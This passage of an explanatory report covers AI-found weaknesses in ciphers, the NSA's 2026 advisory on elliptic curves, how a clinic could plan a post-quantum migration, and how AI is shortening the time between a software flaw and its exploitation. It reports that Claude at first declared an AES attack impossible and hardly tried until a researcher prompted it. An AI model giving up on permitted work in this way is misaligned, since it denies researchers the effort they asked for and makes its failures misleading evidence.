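The US agencies' warning about the AI companies' private disclosures came two days later. The NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

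Nobody has published that discovery. Most of what outsiders believe about it comes from close readings of the NSA's wording. The fullest is *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), by Filippo Valsorda, the cryptography engineer who calculated the resources that quantum attacks on AES would need. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The two in wide use are P-256, a US government standard, and Curve25519.

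The NSA asks organisations to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. Its examples include every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, which rules out P-256 without naming it. They also include EdDSA, a signature method that uses Curve25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly runs on curves with about 256 bits of group size. The NSA accepts P-384 or RSA for now from organisations that can't yet install post-quantum signatures. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only if quantum computers had also advanced a lot, and the NSA doesn't mention any such advance.

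The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA dropped P-256 in 2015, the same year as the older of the two approved lists. A notice that repeated standing policy would therefore have excluded P-256 whatever the AI companies had found. The stopgaps are more informative to an outsider, because an agency that had just learned of a serious attack on RSA or P-384 would be unlikely to recommend either as a stopgap, even for a few months.

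Google announced on December 4 that Chrome will show a full-page warning after March 15 on sites whose certificates depend on P-256. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from the curve but said it had no inside information, so its decision is not additional evidence. According to a Reuters report on CNA, just over half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key. An updated version of the report, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), quotes the cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi, who said that the discoveries had probably "partially weakened" a larger family of curves that includes P-256. He saw no sign that the browser makers believed a practical break existed.

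Sources disagree about whether the discovery affects RSA. Wang (*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, 2026) cites the Financial Times as saying it does not, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, mentioned RSA in his own warning (Constantin, *Prince*, 2026). Wang mainly suggests that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015 and that AI models have now rediscovered it. This would explain why the agency dropped P-256 that year, but Wang presents it as a suspicion and has no direct evidence.

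The newest account, from December 6, is *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), on the political website Freedom Bunker. It relays a report by Axios that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also says the government has asked the companies to pause the work.

The companies have not disclosed which curves they attacked, by what method, whether the attack carries over to larger curves, or how many bits of security are left. The number of bits left would settle the audit's verdict. The Bitcoin machinery of 2026 could test about 2^70 keys a second. If each step of the attack took as much computation as testing a key, that machinery would need 34 years for an attack of 2^100 steps and 17 minutes for one of 2^80. Steps on a curve take more computation than that, so the real times would be longer. Buterin's remark that the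 attack is beyond a laptop but leaves less than 128 bits of security is consistent with both step counts. If the clinic's software used only a 256-bit curve to send the AES key, nobody outside a few companies and agencies can tell whether its promise will hold until 2046.

### How large a jump to allow for

HAWK-256 lost 26 bits of security in one step. The steady attacker, who doubles every six months, needs 13 years to gain 26 bits, and 21 years to gain the 42 bits that HAWK-512 lost. The accelerating attacker never gains either amount, because that profile stops at 20 doublings. A growth table describes an attacker who does the same work faster and faster, whereas Claude found a different method in 60 hours.

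A designer who had checked HAWK-512 against both growth curves would have expected it to stay secure for a decade and been proved wrong within a week. The sudden jump therefore matters most for public-key schemes, and the smooth profiles are mainly useful for estimating how long the margin lasts if no jump happens.

ML-KEM has lost security gradually, in small steps. Bernstein (2026) thought that the loss from an idea in a February paper, if the idea worked, would combine with a larger loss from an October 2025 paper. A growth rate can describe such losses reasonably well. But a scheme may lose a few bits of security a year for a long time and then lose 40 in a weekend, with no warning in its earlier history.

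The result also depends on whether an auditor applies HAWK's loss as a number of bits or as a share of the total. Suppose somebody found a comparable attack on AES-128. A loss of 26 bits would reduce the clinic's 39-bit margin to 13. A loss of 28% to 41% would be 36 to 52 bits, leaving a margin of 3 bits at best and none at worst. A 256-bit key would still have more than 150 bits after a 41% loss. The share is probably the better guide, since HAWK's larger versions lost more bits than the small one. Nobody has found such an attack on AES, and the modest gain on seven rounds is a reason to doubt that one exists.

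In July, Green judged that models were good at combining known results but had not shown the kind of intuition it would take to break a well-made secret-key cipher. He expected them to do better against public-key schemes, which too few people have studied. The lattice algorithm appeared four months later. Before reading it, Aaronson expected it to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally, which would be more than a thorough use of old tools. Anthropic says that in about a year its models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. These two or three data points are too few to estimate a growth rate, but they make it unwise to treat any limit observed in July as permanent.

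### What the record leaves out

The published results are almost all successes, so the list would look much the same whether Claude had attacked five ciphers and weakened them all or attacked 500 and weakened the same five. Anthropic mentions limited gains, of less than a factor of ten, against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, but it doesn't list everything it tried. The review group asked AI companies to publish their attempts, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

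A fixed set of tests would help, because a model's failures count in the score. Anthropic built one called CryptanalysisBench with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. It packages many ciphers so that anyone can measure how well a model attacks them, and Anthropic plans to repeat the tests as models improve. An auditor could eventually use the repeated scores to measure how fast codebreaking improves, instead of borrowing a growth rate from AI research.

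A failed attempt may be weak evidence that a cipher is secure, because the model may have given up too early. When Anthropic first asked Claude to attack AES, it responded that the task was impossible and hardly tried. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Three more prompts and three days of work on seven-round AES led to the main idea behind the attack.

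The record also leaves out successes, probably including the most important ones. It doesn't include whatever prompted the NSA notice. So the public list may overstate how well AI can attack an average cipher and omit the best attack AI has found.

Checking an attack is also slow. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they weren't cryptographers and had to learn the field. Green calls verification the new bottleneck, since models are even better at producing results that only look real. Proof checkers such as Lean help, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Verification delays publication more than it delays a criminal, who can test a key-recovery attack by running it and doesn't need to know why it works.

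Some claims turn out to be wrong. On December 4, during the excitement about the NSA notice, the investor Martin Shkreli joked that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

Daniel Simon's claim deserved to be taken seriously because he had invented one of the first quantum algorithms, which helped inspire Shor's. On July 31, 2026, Simon, who now works at Amazon, posted a draft describing a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Other researchers had already shown how to turn such an algorithm into attacks on lattice problems, so it would have undermined the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA against quantum computers. Keyfactor, a company that sells certificate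 software, lists the claim as refuted on August 15, when Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry published a proof that the approach cannot work. An auditor who had marked ML-KEM as failing because of Simon's draft would have had to reverse the verdict two weeks later. Simon posted a revised version in October, and by the middle of that month Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had not withdrawn their objection.

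## Replacing a cipher before it fails

HAWK's designers could withdraw it within a day because no product depended on it. Replacing a cipher already used in browsers, mail programs and medical devices takes years, and their owners have to finish before somebody breaks the cipher.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca wrote this condition as an inequality. Planners use it mainly for quantum computers, but it works for any kind of break. Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, call the time that data must stay secure x, the time needed to replace the cipher y, and the time until somebody can break it z. There is a problem if

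x + y > z

The first two times add up because people keep using the old cipher until the replacement is finished. Suppose the clinic needs two years to replace its public-key method. The last message under the old method goes out at the end of 2028 and must stay secret until the end of 2048, so the old method must remain unbroken for 22 years from now. If somebody breaks it in 2040, even an instant replacement today would not protect the messages the clinic has already sent.

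Owners tend to underestimate y. Installing a supplier's patch may take a few weeks, but Banerjee and colleagues measure y from when suppliers begin work on the new cipher to when the owner switches off the last device that can't use it. That period also includes testing, certification and often new hardware, such as smart cards and their readers.

Nobody knows z, and a single idea can shorten it. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) gives an example. People thought that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take a machine with 20 million qubits. If the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every 18 months, which is only a guess, such a machine would arrive in 2052. In 2025 Craig Gidney showed that fewer than a million qubits would be enough, which moved the date to 2045 without any change in the hardware. AI has begun to contribute to such reductions. Infosecurity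 Magazine reports that a paper of November 23, 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to make the quantum attack on RSA more efficient.

Planners usually set z by guessing when a large quantum computer will arrive. Self-improving AI adds a second way for the cipher to fail, through a new attack that runs on ordinary computers and so needs no new hardware. The auditor has to use the earlier of the two dates.

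### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an eavesdropper stores a ciphertext and decrypts it after somebody breaks the cipher. The clinic can't protect a message once it has been recorded, because it can't re-encrypt the eavesdropper's copy. That copy contains the encrypted AES key as well as the encrypted message, so breaking the public-key method reveals both, however strong AES is. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

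Internet companies therefore replaced key exchange first, which was also easier because it mostly means changing one software library. At Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, post-quantum key exchange protected just over half of human traffic in October 2025. The share was 73% in December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. But only 18% of origin servers, the computers that hold the websites, support it. A page can therefore travel from the origin server to Cloudflare without the new protection, even if it is protected from there to the visitor. These figures cover only web traffic through Cloudflare.

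Signatures can be replaced later than ciphers. A browser checks a website's signature as soon as it receives it, so a forger in 2040 can't interfere with a connection made in 2027. A website that switches to a stronger signature a day before the old one is broken has switched in time, provided that browsers also stop accepting the old one.

However, Cloudflare writes that "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic". Somebody who can forge signatures can log in as an administrator or send out malicious software updates. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) counts long-lived keys, including those that sign software, among the most exposed, because one broken key gives an attacker access until somebody notices and revokes the key. Revocation works only on devices that can stop trusting the key.

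### A device that cannot change its key

Suppose the clinic buys an infusion pump in January 2027 and plans to use it for 15 years. The manufacturer signs every update to the pump's firmware, the built-in software that controls its hardware. The pump checks each signature with a public key that the factory wrote into permanent memory, so neither malware nor the manufacturer can replace the key.

If somebody breaks the signature scheme in 2035, they can compute the manufacturer's secret key from the public key stored in every pump. They can then sign firmware that every pump will accept. The manufacturer can't send out a new public key, so the clinic has to replace the pump or disconnect it from anything that could deliver an update. The NSA similarly advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

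For the pump, x is 15 years. The manufacturer can't migrate pumps it has already sold, so y is how long it keeps selling the old design. If a redesign takes three years, the last old pump leaves the factory in January 2030 and stays in use until January 2045. The signature scheme then has to last 18 years.

Nobody can supply a date for z, so it makes more sense to work with the yearly chance of a structural break, which is a discovery that exploits a scheme's mathematics to defeat it at the key size in use. If that chance is 2%, the scheme survives the 15 years with probability 0.98^15, or 74%. If it is 10%, the probability is 0.9^15, or 21%.

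Both rates are illustrative. RSA has survived since 1977 with ever longer keys, while HAWK passed two years of expert review and then lost a large part of its strength within days, so almost any rate in this range would be a reasonable choice for a new scheme. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, and self-improving AI is a reason to expect the rate to rise. If it started at 2% and doubled every five years, the chance of survival would be 49% instead of 74%.

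### Two schemes instead of one

The manufacturer could put public keys for two different signature schemes in the pump and program it to require both signatures, a combination cryptographers call a hybrid. An attacker then has to break both schemes. If the breaks are independent, their probabilities multiply. A scheme with a 2% chance of being broken each year has a 26% chance of being broken within 15 years, and the chance that two such schemes are both broken is 0.26 × 0.26, or 7%. At 10% a year, the chance is 79% for one scheme and 63% for both. The second scheme therefore helps a lot when breaks are rare, but much less when each scheme is likely to be broken.

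The breaks may not be independent. ML-DSA and FN-DSA, for example, both depend on structured lattices, so one discovery might defeat both. Suppose each scheme has a 2% yearly risk of being broken, and half of that risk comes from discoveries that would also break the other. The pump then faces a 1% yearly chance of losing both schemes at once, and its total chance of failure over 15 years is 16% instead of 7%. If all the risk is shared, the total returns to 26% and the second signature adds no protection.

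| Design of the pump | Chance of failure by January 2042, at 2% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme | 26% | 79% |
| Two independent schemes, pump accepts either signature | 45% | 96% |
| Two schemes with half the risk shared, pump requires both signatures | 16% | 68% |
| Two independent schemes, pump requires both | 7% | 63% |
| The same, and the manufacturer replaces a broken scheme by the end of that year | 0.6% | 14% |

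The second row describes an easy mistake. If an engineer lets the pump accept either signature, perhaps to support older tools, the pump is less secure than one that uses a single scheme, because an attacker can choose which scheme to break.

In the last row, an attacker succeeds only if both schemes are broken in the same year. The improvement is large, but it depends on the manufacturer being able to change the pump's keys and learning of the first break. It is also smaller when a single discovery can break both schemes. If half the risk is shared in this way, fast replacement still leaves a 14% chance of failure at the lower rate, nearly all of it from such discoveries.

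It can be hard to judge how much two schemes share. HQC, NIST's chosen backup for ML-KEM, depends on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. But both schemes use repeating patterns to keep their keys small, and a new way to exploit such patterns in one might also work on the other.

Browsers and servers already commonly use hybrids for key exchange. In the usual one, X25519MLKEM768, they agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with the middle version of ML-KEM. They derive the encryption key from both, and an attacker who knows only one of the secrets can't predict the key. The curve adds just 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM needs. It mainly protects against somebody finding a flaw in ML-KEM before quantum computers arrive, since its mathematics has little in common with the lattices ML-KEM relies on. It won't help against a quantum computer, and it would help less than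 expected if the rumours of a weakness in 256-bit curves are true.

The independent cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers encourage hybrids "based on different mathematical foundations", Infosecurity Magazine reports. But the US budget office's director, Vought (2026), calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* and tells agencies to weigh the added complexity first. Even joining the two secrets adds some complexity. Banerjee and colleagues explain that putting one after the other is the simplest method, but some protocols must also mix in the ciphertexts and public keys so that an attacker can't swap parts between sessions. The cryptographers' advice is easier to defend for web key exchange, where browsers have already done this work and the overhead is 64 bytes.

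### Signatures built from hashes

The pump could instead use signatures that don't depend on lattices, codes or curves. In the 1970s, Leslie Lamport and Ralph Merkle worked out how to sign using only a hash function.

Before signing a single bit, the manufacturer picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign a 0, it reveals the first string, which anybody can hash and compare with the published value. To forge a 1, an attacker would have to find a string that gives the second published hash, which means reversing the hash function. With 256 such pairs, the manufacturer can sign the 256-bit fingerprint of a firmware file.

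Such a key is safe for only one signature. If the manufacturer signs two files with it, their fingerprints differ in about 128 places, and the attacker learns both strings for each of those places. Finding a malicious file that matches the signed ones in the remaining 128 places takes about 2^128 attempts. A third signature leaves about 64 places to match, and a fourth leaves about 32, at which point a laptop could find a matching file within minutes.

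Merkle's solution was to hash many one-time public keys in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This last hash is the permanent public key. Each signature includes the few hashes needed to connect its one-time key to the permanent one. A tree with 1,024 one-time keys has ten levels. If the manufacturer issued an update every month for 15 years, it would use only 180 of those keys.

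The manufacturer must never use a one-time key twice, so it has to keep an exact record of which ones it has used. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a 20-year signing key will probably outlive the machine that stores it, so somebody will have to move it or restore it from a backup after a failure. An old backup won't list the one-time keys used since it was made. They suggest signing a batch of firmware and then retiring the signing key. That advice doesn't suit a pump with one permanent key, whose manufacturer would have to divide the tree of one-time keys in advance, for instance by giving each signing machine its own set.

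The US standard SLH-DSA does not need a record, but its signatures are larger and take longer to make. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists extra versions of SLH-DSA, drafted in April 2026, for keys that sign only a limited number of times. These versions should suit firmware.

Hash-based signatures also need fewer assumptions than the alternatives. ML-DSA and nearly every other signature scheme hash the file first, so a bad enough break of their hash function would let attackers forge signatures. Hash-based schemes rely on the hash function alone, without a second assumption about lattices or curves. The NSA's list of approved algorithms, which Stern (2026) reproduces, includes two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, specifically for signing software and firmware. Either would probably be safer for the pump than a hybrid of two lattice schemes.

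### What the alternatives cost

The table gives sizes in bytes. For signatures, the size of the public key usually matters less than the size of the signature, because a device may need to store the key only once. For key exchange, the figure is the total that the two sides send.

| Choice | Size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 signature | 64, key 64 | Shor's quantum algorithm breaks it |
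| RSA signature, 3,072 bits | 384, key 384 | The same |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420, key 1,312 | Depends on structured lattices |
| ML-DSA, largest version | About 4,600, key 2,592 | The same, with more margin |
| LMS with about a million one-time keys | About 1,100, key about 50 | Needs an exact record of used keys |
| SLH-DSA | About 7,900 to 49,900, key 32 to 64 | Large signatures, slow signing |
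| X25519MLKEM768 key exchange | 2,336 | Depends on a structured lattice after quantum computers arrive |
| ML-KEM, largest version | 3,136 | Depends on a structured lattice |
| HQC, smallest version | About 6,700 | Structured codes, standard unfinished |
| FrodoKEM, smallest version | About 19,000 | Size |
| Classic McEliece, smallest version | About 261,000 | Size, nearly all of it in the public key |

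The simplest choice is a longer key. It can offset gradual losses of security, and even a proportional loss like HAWK's, but it can't offset an attack that gets only slightly harder as keys get longer. Banerjee and colleagues note that an RSA key would have to be many gigabytes long to withstand a quantum computer.

An 8,000-byte signature adds little to a firmware file of several megabytes, but signature size matters far more for web connections. A web connection typically involves five signatures and two public keys, as Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) explains. The server signs the connection itself, one authority signs the site's certificate, another signs that authority's certificate, and two public logs each sign a promise to record the site's certificate. Together, the signatures and keys take 448 bytes per new connection with P-256, and would take 14,724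 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA.

Cloudflare and Google therefore want to replace ordinary certificates with Merkle Tree Certificates, which use the same kind of tree as hash-based signatures. An authority signs one tree that covers a large batch of certificates, and browsers fetch the top of the tree in advance. Each site then sends one signature, one public key and a short list of hashes. These total about 4,400 bytes when the batch holds a million certificates.

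The clinic's email is an easier case than the web because the patient's mail program can keep one public key for years, while a browser makes a fresh key for each connection. A Classic McEliece key is about as large as a small photograph, but the clinic would have to download it only once, and each message would then carry about 100 extra bytes. FrodoKEM would add nearly 10,000 bytes to each message, which few people would notice. For a promise that runs to 2046, a hybrid of ML-KEM with one of these two looks practical, and Anthropic's failed attacks on unstructured lattices are slight evidence in FrodoKEM's favour. However, the patient's mail program has to support the same combination.

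### How crypto-agility goes wrong

Any of these choices may turn out to be a mistake, which is the argument for crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. Crypto-agility shortens the migration time, y in Mosca's inequality. Vought lists the software agencies need for it: libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, configuration files that choose among them, protocols that let two machines agree on one, and key stores that can hold new kinds of key. For hardware, the NSA asks buyers to require spare processing power and memory for algorithms that don't exist yet, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

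A pump with changeable keys should accept a new public key only if the manufacturer has signed it, and the pump checks that signature with the old key. An attacker who has already broken the old scheme can therefore sign a replacement key too. The manufacturer has to send the new key before that happens, or give the pump a second permanent key from a different family and use it only to authorise replacements. A hash-based key suits this purpose because the manufacturer would need it only a few times.

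Agility can also let attackers choose the cipher. When a browser connects to a server, it sends a list of the algorithms it supports. In a downgrade attack, an attacker between the two deletes the strong ones from the list, so the server picks a weak one that the attacker can break. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted deliberately weakened 512-bit keys from the 1990s, and that attackers could force browsers to use them.

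TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol, counters this by having the server sign a record of everything the two sides have sent, so the browser notices if the list has changed. But an attacker who can forge the server's signature can also forge that record, or impersonate the server. Adding a post-quantum algorithm to a browser therefore doesn't protect its user until the browser refuses the weak one. For this reason, Vought tells agencies to make sure they can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms.

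The configuration file is another risk. If an administrator can change the cipher by editing one line, so can an intruder who gets the administrator's password. The file then becomes part of the trusted base, the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. Each extra algorithm also adds code, which may have flaws unrelated to the algorithm's mathematics.

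Many organisations first struggle to find where they use cryptography. MeriTalk cites the security company QuSecure, which says changes take years because applications and devices often ship with their own cryptographic code, so an organisation has to update many separate copies.

### How long past changes took

NIST approved AES in 2001 as the successor to the DES cipher. Triple DES, which applies DES three times to make up for its short key, was meant to be temporary. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Crypto-Agility, According to NIST?* notes that NIST did not phase it out until 2024, 23 years after it approved AES.

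The hash function SHA-1 has stayed in use about as long after its first serious failure. Researchers published a theoretical attack in 2005, and in 2017 others produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. NIST plans to end the use of SHA-1 by the end of 2030. AppViewX's *NIST Releases New Report on Crypto-Agility* reports that NIST attributes such delays to the need for new systems to keep working with old ones.

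NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at the same pace the world would finish between 2034 and 2044. The clinic's pump is due to be retired in 2042, within that range.

Changes can go much faster where one company controls the software and the old keys expire by themselves. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says that Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities whose own keys use P-256 from March 15, 2027, little more than three months after the announcement. El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* reports that over 99% of the affected certificates expire before that date, so most sites only have to renew with a different authority.

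Chrome's rule is narrower than some news reports suggested. A site with its own P-256 key will not trigger the warning if the authorities above it use other algorithms, though Google urges such sites to change their keys too. The distinction matters because more than half of new certificates contain a P-256 key, while authorities with P-256 keys signed only 27.5% of the certificates issued in November, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Google had good reason to start with the authorities, because somebody who breaks an authority's key can create certificates for any site, rather than impersonate just one.

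### The present deadlines

The US government has set several deadlines, and reports often mix them up. The White House's 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, covers only high-value and high-impact systems and sets different dates for key exchange and signatures. Vought's memo adds other systems with highly sensitive data to the group with earlier deadlines and keeps 2035 for the rest. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* mistakenly says that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The order is numbered 14409 on the White House website and 14412 in the Federal Register.

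| Who has to change | What they must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new national security systems | Choose quantum-resistant algorithms | From January 2027 |
| Websites that want Chrome's trust | Avoid authorities with P-256 keys | March 15, 2027 |
| Federal high-value and high-impact systems | Use post-quantum key exchange | December 31, 2030 |
| The same systems | Use post-quantum signatures | December 31, 2031 |
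| Other federal civilian systems | Complete the change | 2035 |

NIST's own schedule is consistent with these dates. After 2030, NIST will deprecate public-key methods that quantum computers can break, so owners may still use them but must accept the risk. After 2035, it will disallow them. A federal hospital that bought an infusion pump with an elliptic-curve key in January 2027 would therefore have to stop relying on that key about six years before the pump wore out, or ten years if the pump belonged to a high-impact system.

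National security systems follow separate rules called CNSA 2.0. These require AES-256 and the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, and the hash-based schemes for firmware. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that older systems that can't run quantum-resistant algorithms are to be removed by 2030.

The NSA's notice of December 2, 2026 first lists adopting CNSA 2.0 and making an inventory of the cryptography in use, and it gives priority to firmware signatures and keys built into hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that these algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". Buyers who ignore this priority may later have to replace the hardware.

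The executive order names only quantum computers as the threat, so nobody chose its dates with a self-improving AI attacker in mind. In its notice, the NSA responds to discoveries by AI companies and asks for speed, but it doesn't change the dates. A scheme that has to last from the end of 2026 until the end of 2035 has a 17% chance of being broken in that time at the illustrative yearly risk of 2%, and a 61% chance at 10%.

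## Measuring the time between a software flaw and its repair

Some repairs have to happen much faster than a change of cipher. The clinic's mail program, like any large program, contains undiscovered flaws. When somebody finds one, the supplier publishes a corrected version, called a patch, and the clinic installs it. Defenders ordinarily assume that attackers need days or weeks to find a flaw, or to turn a published patch into an attack, and that this leaves time to repair and respond.

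### Five steps to a repaired machine

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on unrepaired machines. Its length depends on five steps, and AI speeds up some of them more than others.

1. Discovery: somebody notices the flaw. AI shortens this step for anyone with a good model, whether they defend or attack.
2. Disclosure: the finder tells the program's maintainers, usually in secret. AI can write the report in minutes, but the maintainers still have to check whether it is true.
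3. Fix: the maintainers correct the code. AI can draft a correction, but people decide whether it would break other software that depends on the program.
4. Release: the patch becomes public. Attackers can now compare the old and new code to see what changed, which leads them to the flaw. AI speeds up the comparison and the writing of an attack.
5. Installation: each owner installs the patch. AI has changed this step least, because it depends on whether the owner notices the patch, tests it and restarts the machine.

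An attacker who finds the flaw first can skip steps 2 to 5. Security people call such a flaw a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to repair it. They call a flaw that is already public an n-day.

### What an early attack meets

Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every 20 days after a patch is released. The unpatched share after t days is then 2^(−t/20). An attack on day 40 could affect 25% of the machines, while an attack on day 2 could affect 93%.

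To bring the share of machines still unpatched on day 2 back down to 25%, owners would have to halve the number of unpatched machines every day. They would have to install patches 20 times as fast as before to keep up with the attackers' equal speedup.

Most of the harm comes from the first few doublings in the attacker's speed. If the steady attacker needs 40 days now, four doublings over two years cut that to 2.5 days, when 92% of machines are still unpatched. The accelerating attacker doubles its speed seven times in the same two years and needs about 7.5 hours, but the share of unpatched machines is only slightly higher then, at 99%. So the weak form of self-improvement is enough to make this assumption fail almost completely.

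### How long attackers take

Companies that track attacks measure this time in different ways. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, uses the average time between a patch and the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average for several years. The security firm VulnCheck measures from the day a flaw enters the public CVE catalogue and takes the median, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives the median time until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw as exploited.

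| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean, patch to first attack | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| VulnCheck | Median, publication to known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |

Mandiant's number is negative because attackers started, on average, a week before the patch existed. All three measures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. VulnCheck's median is so much longer partly because it includes flaws that were public for years before anyone attacked them.

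All three times are getting shorter, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the flaws were published has not risen steadily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. It fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

The most useful figure for a clinic that patches once a month is VulnCheck's count of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. Of the nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, roughly 200 were exploited within that window, and VulnCheck says this early activity has been steady.

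Google's count suggests that attackers are turning patches into exploits faster. Attackers exploited 18 new flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days must have risen from about 2.5 to 7. Google thinks AI tools that analyse patches may have helped attackers, but it hasn't shown that they did. In one case, an AI system discovered a flaw, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

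Defenders have also become faster. The testing company Synack found that its customers took 38 days on average to repair a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026). These customers pay for regular security tests, so a small clinic is probably slower.

### More flaws and a steady share under attack

By mid-November 2026, Abdullahi was advising security teams to look beyond severity scores when deciding what to patch (*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The year's total was already more than twice the 48,244 flaws recorded in 2025. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%.

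If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of published flaws, they would exploit about 675 of those published in 2025 and 1,400 of the first 100,000 published in 2026. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, so the pace had not doubled by the middle of the year. But publication sped up after June, and attackers often take months to use a flaw, so the second half of the year will be a better test of whether exploitation rises with publication.

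The number of new flaws has already risen. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) reports more than 17,000 a month in October and November, up from about 4,000 a month in 2025. If one flaw in 200 affects software that the clinic uses, it must now deal with 85 a month instead of 20. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers will eventually exploit about one of those 85, and the clinic doesn't know which one.

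Suppliers often fix many flaws with one update, so the clinic won't have to install 85 patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It credits language models for the volume.

Microsoft can pay people to turn reports into fixes, but many smaller projects rely on a few volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its strongest hacking model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review of the ledger, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or about 22 without a recorded fix for each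 one marked as fixed. Some of those 4,866 flaws may be minor, and the ledger may lag behind the repairs. But an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws without seeing the ledger.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. If the steady attacker's six-month doubling applies to exploit writing, this lead is a sudden jump of a little over one doubling.

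The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Developers had already checked curl with other AI scanners.

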